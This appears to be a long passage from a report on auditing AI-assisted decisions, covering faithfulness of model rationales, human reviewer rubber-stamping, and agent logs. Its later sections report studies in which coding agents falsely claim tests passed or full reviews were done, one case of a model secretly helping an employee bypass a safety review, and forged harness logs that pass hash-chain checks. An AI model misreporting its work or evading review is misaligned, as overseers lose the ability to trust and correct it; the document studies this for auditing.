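Rastogi designed the study mainly to detect an effect in the lower left cell, but found none. The significant result in the lower right disappears when one model, Mistral-7B, is excluded. Even the result in the upper left is weaker in the third of cases where the two added sentences were most similar in fluency.

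The study's strongest result came from tests with six options, where the same irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected option than when it went to an unmentioned one (p = 0.0008). An auditor who only added dates to the letter and saw the output change could therefore mistake the effect of editing the letter for the effect of the dates. Repeating the test with an irrelevant sentence in place of the dates guards against this.

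A simpler check, comparing the model's reasons with the input, caught more. About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile contained the fact described as missing. An auditor can find such errors without rerunning the model, for example when the applicant's letter gives the dates of the hospital stay but the rationale lists them as missing.

Models also give reasons more often when asked for them. In a pilot study, they named a rejected option and what it lacked in 20.8% of cases without prompting and in 72.5% when asked, but their accuracy stayed at about 68%. If a template requires a reason, the model will usually give one, so an auditor shouldn't treat the reason as a sign of a more careful decision.

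One version of Rastogi's code for extracting the model's choice sometimes returned the option the model had just rejected. This happened in 17.1% of the responses where it could be checked, and would have raised the number of significant results from four to six. Khatchadourian's hidden parser defaults caused a similar problem.

All the models were small and open, and the profiles concerned birth dates, death dates, parents and directors, so the results are not an estimate of how often an employer's model gives true reasons for rejecting job applicants. But the method would be easy to apply to hiring, because it needs only the original input and access to the model.

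### Experiments for a dollar or two

Testing one stated reason doesn't reveal a cause that the model left out. For that, the auditor has to try several changes. Karvonen and colleagues automated this with a system called CHIVE, which works in four stages:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
2. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
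3. The second model runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt, collects new answers and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. An independent judge model scores how well the experiments support the explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B was given a short program and, in 26 of 30 answers, gave the wrong range for a function that generates random numbers. When the system renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. The original names had misled the model because the code didn't use them in their usual sense.

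In another case, closer to what a company's auditor might face, a model helped an employee get around a safety review in secret. The experiments traced this to the company's standing instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". The model might never have mentioned that instruction in a chain of thought or an explanation.

An investigation costs roughly $1 to $2 in model fees, and cheaper investigator models can cut this by more than 90%. At the higher price, a lender could examine 100 refusals for about $200. The measured results are more reliable than the explanations drawn from them. Karvonen and colleagues accept that many explanations are probably partly wrong or miss an important cause, and they use only the experimental outcomes as ground truth.

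### Tools that read a model's internals

An auditor might hope to examine the model's internals instead of running experiments. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools for reading activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. One answers questions about the activations, another describes them in ordinary language, and the third, a sparse autoencoder, breaks them into labelled features. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, then predicted, with and without each tool, whether the edit would change the model's behaviour.

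None of the three tools improved the predictions. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with them, and extensive prompt tuning did not help. The tools usually picked up the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. The descriptions in ordinary language explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

The same kinds of tools have helped auditors find hidden objectives and secrets that researchers had trained into models. They may therefore help detect that something is wrong with a model, even if they can't yet explain an individual output. The study also left out methods that change the activations, because a predictor that could use them would not need to predict. Most lenders can't use any of these tools on a hosted model because they can't access its internals.

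### When explanations do help

Asking for a full account of what happened inside the model may be too strict. Karvonen and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model would do with a different input. By that standard, "the letter gives no dates" is a good reason if letters with dates usually succeed, regardless of how the model reached its answer. An early study of this kind found that people could not predict models' behaviour precisely from their explanations, though Rastogi notes that a later one reports otherwise. The evidence is mixed, and dismissing self-explanations as noise would be wrong.

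Training can also make models better at describing themselves. Karvonen and colleagues used the results of their experiments to train models on yes-or-no questions about the models' own behaviour, such as whether renaming the two inputs would change the answer. The trained models improved on new investigations, on prompts from a different source and on planted hints, none of which were in the training. Earlier methods had not generalised well. One raised performance by 35 percentage points in tests with planted hints but by only 2 on more general questions.

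Training models to write full explanations, which are what a rationale field contains, gave weaker and mixed results. A lender that can question the model can usually also make the edit and see what happens, so the model's predictions would mainly help it choose which edits to try. Liu and colleagues instead trained models so that their predictions depended more on the steps they presented as support. This improved faithfulness by the study's measure without reducing accuracy.

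Barez and colleagues are among the stronger critics of the chain of thought, but they still recommend using it for communication and monitoring. If the model writes in its chain of thought that it is relying on the officer's comment, the auditor has a valuable lead, but if it doesn't mention the comment, that is much weaker evidence that the comment played no part.

### What a recorded reason supports

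A reason in a decision summary is a claim that somebody can test. It is not an observation of the process that produced the decision. For the letter, the claim is that the model would probably have accepted it if it had given the dates. Suppose the auditor runs four versions of the prompt 30 times each, with these invented results:

| Version of the prompt | "Not a sufficient reason" |
|---|---|
| Original letter, with the officer's comment | 27 of 30 |
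| Hospital dates added | 6 of 30 |
| Irrelevant sentence of the same length added instead | 26 of 30 |
| No dates added, officer's comment removed | 9 of 30 |

The stated reason passes, since the dates changed the usual output and the irrelevant sentence did not. But the officer's comment mattered almost as much, and the rationale field left it out. With only the first three versions, the auditor would have accepted a reason that was true but seriously incomplete. Nothing in the letter or the rationale suggests the fourth version, so the auditor has to think of it by reading the whole prompt and asking what else could have changed the decision.

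A lender that ran these tests could give the applicant a better explanation than the model's own. It could state that the missing dates and the officer's comment each affected the result, and support both statements with saved outputs. That would be closer than the model's explanation to the GDPR's standard of explaining the principles actually applied. However, the tests only show what the model tends to do with this letter, so the lender would need to run new ones for an applicant with a different letter.

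The rationale field should therefore record which of the three texts it contains, the prompt that produced that text, and links to any tests of the reason with their raw outputs. If nobody tested the reason before the provider withdrew the model, an auditor can report at most that the reason fits the input.

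## What the human reviewer's entry shows

The human reviewer's entry records that someone approved, changed or overrode the system's proposal. A lender that cannot show why its model favoured a refusal may point to the last entry in the loan summary, "A loan officer approved the refusal", and argue that a person made the decision.

Organisations have good reasons to want an entry from a human reviewer. When a person exercises real judgement, the decision can fall outside the GDPR's right to an explanation. Other laws and some contracts require a qualified person to make certain decisions.

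Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. For remote biometric identification, at least two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 will require deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a record of how a reviewer handled each loan.

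*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that rules of this kind assume reviewers can examine everything they approve. When the volume stays above their capacity, they review in name only. A reviewer may then take the blame for errors they had no real control over, a position the researcher Madeleine Elish called a "moral crumple zone".

### What an approval proves

An approval proves only that an officer's account sent a command at a certain time. The officer may have read the file and agreed, but the same entry would appear if the officer agreed for a different reason, misread the score, never opened the file, or disagreed but had no authority to object. An override is better evidence that a person was involved, since it departs from what the system proposed. But Solozobov accepts that trace data alone cannot distinguish a substantive override from a ceremonial one.

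A single approval can also cover several documents. In the email example from Zhao and colleagues, the firm's policy allows this when the documents are for the same recipient. That may be sensible, but an auditor who counts approved documents will overestimate how often a person stopped to decide.

Software can record an approval that nobody gave. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), law students checked court files against a list of legal requirements. If a student ran out of time, the software marked the unfinished requirements as satisfied. This rule was workable for an experiment, but in a live system an auditor could mistake the automatic entry for a reviewer's finding.

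### The 1.2-second reviews at Cigna

The US health insurer Cigna is a well-known case of alleged mass approval. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, reported that company doctors refused over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused about 60,000 in a month. A process called PxDx picked out claims whose treatment did not match an accepted diagnosis. According to internal documents and former employees, the doctors then signed the refusals without opening the patients' files.

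At that average, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time, but the figure doesn't show how they spent it. A doctor who studied a list of 1,000 claims for 20 minutes and then refused them all with one click would also average 1.2 seconds per claim. An auditor would need the size of each batch, a copy of what was on the screen, and the number of claims doctors removed from a batch before signing.

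Cigna Healthcare (2023) replied that PxDx is simple software for matching codes, not AI or an algorithm, and that it covers about 50 low-cost procedures that patients have already had. On a fact page about the process, the company adds that it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks this way and that medical directors review the mismatches. Patients sued in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and stated that its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a refusal.

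The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the patients' case against Cigna proceed. At that stage, the court had to treat the patients' allegations as true. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The court held that Cigna could not reasonably interpret this promise as letting an algorithm decide as long as a director "pushes the button". It also accepted, on the facts alleged, that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

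The court dismissed the claim for the unpaid benefits themselves. A refusal can therefore be correct under the coverage rules and still break a promise about who makes the decision, so an auditor has to check the outcome and the decision-maker separately.

The court used ordinary records to decide a narrower question, whether PxDx had reviewed the claims of three of the six patients. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx refusal generates a separate letter and that there were no such letters for these three. The patients had no evidence to the contrary, so the court found that PxDx had not reviewed their claims.

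The case is still open, and the court has not yet decided how the doctors reviewed the claims. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which proposes 11 January 2027 as the deadline for Cigna to oppose a class action. Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that on 30 October the patients asked to represent a class of 3 million people.

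People also approve in a hurry when no software prompts them. Worledge and colleagues studied default judgments in Los Angeles, which debt collectors can win when the debtor does not respond. Court attorneys spend about four minutes per case checking more than a dozen requirements in files that average about 55 pages, or roughly four seconds per page. The court had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, but the researchers found that six had defects that should have prevented a judgment.

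### How often reviewers follow wrong advice

Experts can give up a correct judgement when an AI suggests a wrong one. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. Of the 40 suggestions, 12 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

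People seem to switch less often if they commit to an answer first. In the experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 (about 7% of all assessments) replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared samples from the US Military Academy and the general public, and also had people answer before they saw advice. They switched to wrong advice at a rate of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other.

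These figures don't measure how much deciding first helps, because the tasks differ and the 7% includes assessments in which the AI was right. But *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that people rely less on bad advice if they have to decide before they see it.

The effort required to object can also affect what reviewers record. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. A form that requires one click to approve but a paragraph to override will probably produce more approvals, whatever the reviewers think.

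AI advice can also improve a review. In the trial by Worledge and colleagues, 66 law students checked debt cases, half of them with an AI assistant that linked each recommendation to a quotation from the file. The students with the assistant got 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements right and took 25.9% less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they accepted a few that unaided students handled correctly. The quotations probably helped by letting students check recommendations quickly.

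### Whose reasons the reviewer writes

Some organisations ask reviewers to explain each decision. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested whether this makes people more careful. In the study, 129 university students each wrote a short research proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it, four of which contained deliberate flaws such as invented references. About half the students had to write a reason for accepting or rejecting each suggestion. These students accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for the other students, and did not reject more of the good suggestions.

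When students accepted a flawed suggestion, they most often gave a vague endorsement such as "worth adding" as their reason. Some repeated the benefits stated in the AI's suggestion, especially when it proposed an unsuitable restructuring of the proposal. Some rejected every flawed suggestion for the same reason, "Not really necessary". Requiring a reason can therefore improve a decision and still reveal little about how the person made it.

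All the students saw the AI's suggestions before they wrote, so the experiment can't show whether they would have given different reasons without them. Other work suggests they might have. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that arguments written by language models changed people's judgements of how plausible an answer was. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a study in which writing with a chatbot's help shifted both the opinions in the text and the writer's own opinions.

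A loan officer who reads the model's reason, "high ratio of debt to income", and then writes "debts too high" may have reached that view independently or copied it. The auditor can't tell which from the similar wording, because the officer and the model had the same file. If the officer wrote the reason before seeing the model's, the agreement is much better evidence of independent judgment.

### People also misreport their own reasons

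A reviewer may give a wrong account of their own reasons, even if they never see the model's. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often cannot identify what influenced them. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour by working out a plausible reason from general ideas about how people behave, much as an outside observer would.

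In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in some trials they used a card trick to swap in the other one. Participants detected only about a quarter of these swaps. Otherwise, they explained a choice they had not made, and some cited details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness.

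Critics have narrowed the conclusion. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that a participant who sees only one arrangement cannot observe an effect that appears only when researchers compare many people. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts more accurately during a task than when asked later why they acted. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment. Unaided participants again missed most of the swaps, but those who had first described their choice in detail with an interviewer's guidance detected 80%.

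Loan officers may do better than people choosing a face, because they apply a written policy rather than their own taste. The criticisms also give auditors a reason to put more weight on an officer's note of what they checked, written during the check, than on an explanation written after a complaint.

### Is it fair to ask more of machines?

Someone could reasonably object that auditors hold AI systems to a standard people don't meet. If a court accepts a loan officer's sincere but possibly mistaken reason, it seems inconsistent to reject a language model's reason because it may not match how the decision was actually made.

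The objection is right that human reasons don't deserve automatic trust. But rerunning a case can test a model's reason and not an officer's, because the officer would remember the file by the second reading. A flaw in one model can also affect every application it scores, whereas a lender's officers make somewhat different mistakes. Both differences are grounds for testing models more, but neither is a reason to assume that people are more honest about their reasons.

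The lender also presents the officer as a check on the model. If the officer mostly repeats what the model wrote, the summary contains one untested reason twice. An auditor can therefore fairly ask for evidence about both the officer and the model, using tests suited to each. To test officers, a lender could send the same file to several of them independently, or give them matched files that differ in one fact.

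### What a stronger entry contains

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers judge the case before they see the AI's recommendation, and that they give a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. It also calls for manageable workloads. An entry built on these ideas might look like this for the loan refusal, with invented details:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
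| Reviewer and authority | Loan officer 27; may approve, refuse or postpone without a manager's consent |
| Shown first, at 10:02 | Application form and credit file, without the score or the proposed outcome |
| Own judgement, at 10:09 | Postpone: the applicant reports the car loan as repaid, and a new credit file is on its way |
| Shown next, at 10:09 | Estimated risk 0.31, cut-off 0.25, proposed refusal and the system's reason |
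| Final decision, at 10:10 | Refuse |
| Reason for agreeing or departing | "Risk is above the cut-off" |

The original entry recorded only an approval. This one shows that the officer noticed the disputed car loan and dropped a sound objection within about a minute of seeing the score. The auditor still doesn't know why the officer dropped it, but can now ask the officer that specific question.

Review times can rule out a careful review more easily than they can prove one. Two seconds is too short to read a long file, but an officer who had it open for seven minutes may have been doing something else. Measuring how long careful work takes gives the auditor a comparison. The research assistants who checked the Los Angeles cases took 14.1 minutes on average, compared with four for the attorneys, although the attorneys had more practice.

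An auditor should also test the officer's authority to object. A right to postpone means little if officers have a quota of 100 files a day or if a manager reverses every objection. The auditor could look up earlier objections and see what happened to the decisions and to the officers who objected.

Officers can game the new form by entering "refuse" as their own judgement every time and waiting for the score. The auditor could check for this by comparing their first judgements with those of other officers on the same files. Independent judgements also take time, so a lender might require them only for a random sample and for the most serious decisions.

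### Override rates and planted errors

The override rate is the share of proposals that reviewers change. To interpret it, an auditor needs an estimate of how often the model is wrong, because a rate of zero could mean that reviewers missed errors or that all the proposals were right. If an independent review of a random sample finds that 5% of the model's proposals are wrong, an officer who approved all of 400 typical proposals probably let about 20 errors through.

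A high override rate is not necessarily good either. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and other studies in which judges often overrode them. Some judges did better than the recommendations, but there was also evidence that racial bias may have influenced overrides. The auditor should therefore ask how many overrides were correct and how many wrong proposals the reviewers missed. If a company sets a target for the override rate, officers can meet it by changing trivial details or reversing borderline cases.

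A planted error is a test file with a proposal that the organisation knows is wrong. If an officer catches 18 of 20 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 90%, though with so few files the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. This tests what the officer does, so it doesn't rely on the officer's own account. The lender must make sure that no planted decision reaches a real applicant.

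A company can inflate the result by planting obvious errors, warning officers when a test is due, or using files that look artificial. The auditor can prevent some of this by choosing the errors and building the files from closed cases. The errors should also be rare. Reviewers who find a mistake in every third file will probably stay more alert than those who see one in a hundred, so a short test with many errors would make everyday review look better than it is.

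## What AI agents leave out of their logs and reports

An officer who reviews a loan scored by a model can open the credit file the model received. When an agent has done the work, the officer often starts from the agent's message describing what it did. Suppose the lender's agent fetches the credit file, looks up the employer, reads the applicant's letters and then writes, "I checked the credit file and confirmed the applicant's employment. I recommend a refusal." The officer can't tell from this message whether the employer lookup failed.

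The language model writes the agent's closing report, but the software that runs the agent, often called a harness, writes the log. The harness passes the model's requests to the tools, returns the results and logs each call as it happens. Because the model doesn't write the log entries, an auditor can check the report against them. But the harness is also part of the audited system, and its log can have gaps too.

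Most of the evidence on both comes from coding agents, because developers have shared records of thousands of their sessions.

### How much of the work a report mentions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared reports with logs in a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions, which contained 355,942 tool calls. They defined omission as the share of the log that the report doesn't mention:

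omission = 1 − (log entries that a claim in the report refers to) / (all log entries)

Across the 5,115 sessions with a usable report and log, the report omitted an average of 90.6% of the logged actions. A language model given only the report also listed the types of action the agent had taken, such as reading a file or running a command. Each list was scored against the log with F1, which is twice the number of matches divided by the combined length of the list and the log, and the average score was 0.202. By this measure, a reader with only the report could recover about a fifth of the log, and only as types of action, without the files or commands involved.

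Much of this follows from the reports' length. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, and the method matches each claim to at most one action. A report with four claims about 59 actions therefore has an omission score of at least 1 − 4/59, or 0.93, even if one claim ("ran the tests after every change") truthfully covers a dozen actions. A flawless list of six of the 59 actions would get an F1 of only 12/65, or 0.18. Reports have to omit some actions because readers wouldn't want 59 entries.

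Agents omitted information at almost the same rate whether or not the work turned out well. The rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so an auditor can't treat an incomplete report as a sign that the session went badly.

### Reports that drift toward the plan

Agents often state a plan before they start, and in these sessions they abandoned an average of 27.7% of the planned steps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether the report then resembles the plan or the work. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of action types and calculated:

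repair index = M(report, plan)/|report| − M(report, log)/|report|

M is the length of the longest series of steps that both sequences contain in the same order, and |report| is the number of steps in the report. Suppose an agent plans to "read, write, run" but reads twice and then writes. If its report implies "read, write, run", all three steps match the plan and two match the log, so the index is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. A positive index means the report is closer to the plan than to the logged work.

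The median index was zero, so reports had no general tendency to follow the plan. But the index rose as the work departed further from the plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55.

Some of that correlation results from how the index is calculated. If the agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the report can't match the plan better than it matches the log. The index can be positive only when planned steps are missing from the log. The study controlled for the lengths of the three sequences, but that doesn't remove this effect. The drift is still plausible, though the correlation probably overstates its strength. An auditor has good reason to read the log closely when an agent changed course.

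### How often reports contain false claims

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure false claims, but their check failed. They used a language model to judge whether the log supported the claims that simple matching rules couldn't place. In a sample of 99 of these claims, the model marked 67% as supported, while a person reading the same logs marked only 36%. Agreement between the model and the person, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.185, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the model's figure of 35.3% unsupported claims. The person's figure can't replace it, because the sample left out the claims that were easy to match. Neither figure measures how often agents lie, since an agent can make an unsupported claim without intending to deceive.

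One agent reported that all tests passed, but its commands had only searched the text of the test files. Another reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge code), but it had only inspected existing work.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) obtained a more usable rate by hand-annotating a sample of 435 reports from the same collection. One author compared each report with the session's records, and another verified the result. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports.

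Of 339 claims that agents retracted after a user challenged them, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, often when the agent had done real work. In one session, the agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The log contained a healthy result, but it was for the previous version. An auditor who looked only for a matching log entry would have accepted the claim.

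Software can help find such claims. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that looks for the kinds of error they had catalogued. It found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it found 59.7%. Both methods compare the report with the session's records, so they can't correct for errors in those records.

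An auditor with little time could start by checking claims of complete success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, all nine unsupported reports claimed full completion. The record did not contradict any of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The sample is small, but the pattern is plausible because an agent has less to gain by falsely reporting a failure.

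### Which omissions matter

Brandes's test for decision records, which is to consider what a reader could no longer do without a given fact, also works for reports. The lending agent can omit that it opened the application form four times without affecting the officer's review, but if it omits the failed employer lookup, the officer may approve a refusal that depends on a check nobody made.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied an omission of this second sort in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave twelve models five review tasks, such as checking a billing service for security problems, and planted defects in the files. A file counted as read if the agent saw even one line unique to it. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading because the agent either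 claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap. Across models, this rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

The missing disclosure mattered because agents that had skipped files also missed more defects:

| What the agent did | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and did not disclose it | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a full review | 58.2% |
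| Skipped files and admitted it | 76.8% |

The agents that admitted they had not checked every file missed the most defects, but their reports were more useful because a reader would know that someone still had to check the remaining files. An auditor should therefore judge the honesty of a report separately from the quality of the work.

More runs covered every file when Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents. Solozobov rated this design lowest for evidence. Among the runs that still missed files, 83% to 100% of the reports were misleading, depending on the model. The five tasks were deliberately demanding, so these rates probably don't apply to short, routine jobs.

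Developers' complaints don't reliably reveal omissions like these. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 sessions and counts a problem only if the developer objected. Inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the problems, according to Smyth and colleagues, but a developer who believed an agent's false claim that it had done a full review would not have objected, so the study would not have counted it.

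### Structured self-reports

A lender could ask the agent to explain itself at every step instead of once at the end. Vispute and Kadam proposed this in March 2026 with their Agent Execution Record. At each step, the agent fills in fields for its intent, what it observed and what it inferred. When it changes its plan, it records the new version and the step that prompted the change. In its final verdict, the agent lists the steps that support its conclusion and the explanations it rejected.

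In Vispute and Kadam's running example, an agent investigates a database that users can't reach. At the second step, it intends to find which server has failed. It observes that one of the three servers isn't accepting connections, infers that this explains the users' problem but not the underlying cause, and revises its plan to examine that server. An ordinary log would contain the command and its output. They argue that nobody can reliably work out the agent's intent from such a log, because two agents can run the same command for different reasons.

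But the agent still writes the fields. Vispute and Kadam accept that it may construct a neat story that doesn't match how it decided, or fill the fields with plausible text that has no content. They respond that doctors' case notes and legal opinions are self-reported too, and that both professions rely on them for audits. They add that a company can test a structured record against experts' verdicts and against the agent's actions, for example by checking whether an agent that wrote "rule out DNS" then ran a DNS check.

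The comparison with medicine is weaker than it sounds, because doctors' notes may not match what they did. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) compared the notes of nine emergency doctors in training with what observers saw during 180 patient visits. The observers could corroborate only 38.5% of the groups of symptoms the doctors documented asking about and 53.2% of the body systems they documented examining. Observers may have missed some of the rest, but the gap is large.

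Medical notes seem to improve when someone checks them. In *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback on Care*, trained people posed as patients and recorded what happened at each visit. Researchers then compared these records with the doctors' notes. After the doctors received feedback, the odds of a note describing something that hadn't happened fell by 26%. The example of case notes therefore supports structured self-reporting most strongly when someone other than the author also keeps an account.

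Vispute and Kadam's design includes such a check. Separate software intercepts the agent's tool calls and shell commands, watches for file changes, and records all of this in logs the agent can't alter. A script then compares these logs with the agent's own record. It would catch an agent that reported a search in the Montreal region but sent the request to Ashburn. The check covers what the agent did but doesn't test its stated reasons. Vispute and Kadam describe how they plan to evaluate the whole design but give no results.

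### How logs lose events

An auditor who checks a report against the log assumes that the log is complete. Ordinary engineering decisions can make it incomplete:

- OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a common standard for logging calls to language models, makes recording the model's input and output optional. A log with the default settings can show how many tokens the model produced but not what it wrote.
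- Microsoft 365 Copilot could use the contents of a file without naming the file in the audit log, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025). Microsoft closed the gap in August 2025.
- In tests for *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), processes that wrote to the same record at the same time lost entries without any error message. Two processes lost 9.66% of the entries and eight lost 31.32%.

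A gap can also come from the harness's rules. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one in SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents that accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the saved records, mostly for this reason. Each record looked complete and orderly, and the researchers noticed the gap only because they had kept a separate copy of the messages.

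### What a hash chain protects

Engineers often protect logs with a hash chain. As *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes it, the software computes a hash for each entry from the entry's content, its number in the sequence and the hash of the entry before:

hashₙ = H(hashₙ₋₁, n, contentₙ)

H is a standard hash function, whose output changes completely if any part of the input changes. If someone changes "refused" to "approved" in entry 40, the entry no longer matches its stored hash. If they also correct that hash, it no longer matches the one used to compute entry 41's hash. An auditor can recompute the chain from the start and find the first break.

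To add a digital signature, the log's writer signs entries with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed them. *Auditable Agents* (2026) ranks signed logs highest for integrity, followed by hash-chained logs, then logs that only prevent deletion and reordering. Only two of the approaches it surveyed protected their records with cryptography or made tampering evident.

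These methods have a weakness when the lender controls the log, because it can change entry 40, recompute every later hash and, if it holds the signing key, sign the new version. It can also delete the latest entries because, as *BioFirewall* (2026) points out, the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. To prevent this, the lender can regularly deposit the latest hash and the number of entries with an outsider, such as a public timestamping service. An outsider matters most in a dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that the integrity checks on Amazon's cloud logs rely on trusting Amazon as the operator, which no longer works if the operator is a party to the dispute.

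Even an outside deposit protects only what the software wrote:

| Problem | Hash chain alone | With the latest hash held by an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Someone without control of the log edits an old entry | Exposed | Exposed |
| The lender edits an entry and recomputes the chain | Hidden | Exposed |
| The lender deletes the latest entries | Hidden | Exposed, if they predate the last deposit |
| The software never wrote an entry | Hidden | Hidden |
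| The software wrote a false entry | Hidden | Hidden |

The first three rows concern integrity, the fourth completeness and the fifth truth. If the harness never logged the failed employer lookup, the chain still runs unbroken from the entry before it to the entry after. *AuditWeave* (2026), which presents a log of this kind, states that it assumes the software records events honestly. For Zhao and colleagues, an intact chain is therefore not enough to support a claim that every action followed a policy. They require evidence that the records captured every action the claim covers.

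Dai and colleagues demonstrated this with aider, another coding harness. They added a hash chain to its record, then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out one of the model's replies, and in the other 14 it added a paragraph the model had never written, containing the claim that every test had passed. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check.

### Checking a record that has one author

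Dai and colleagues also examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None had one, and only three kept a log that the software could add to but not rewrite. A language model made these judgements and had to cite lines of code for each. A model from a different company also found no record that an outsider could check this way. The survey excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

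An auditor with such a record can only read it carefully. To test how much a careful reading can reveal, the researchers ran five harnesses on fourteen coding tasks, for 140 primary runs, and gave the records to three language models. Each model also received the output of the failing test before the run and the final changes to the code, both from outside the harness. The models named the fault that the agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of the runs, compared with 17% or fewer when they had only the final code. As long as they are true, records with a single author are therefore very useful for finding out what went wrong.

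Readers were much worse at noticing when a record was false. The researchers made copies of 115 records and removed, changed or added one item in each:

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Claude did best overall, because Gemini detected more of the altered records but also wrongly flagged two in five genuine ones. Clumsier forgeries might be easier to detect, since the researchers had refined their alterations until a model couldn't reliably identify the altered copy when shown both versions side by side.

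Missing replies were even harder to detect. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of the 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek rejected more of the faithful records than of the incomplete ones.

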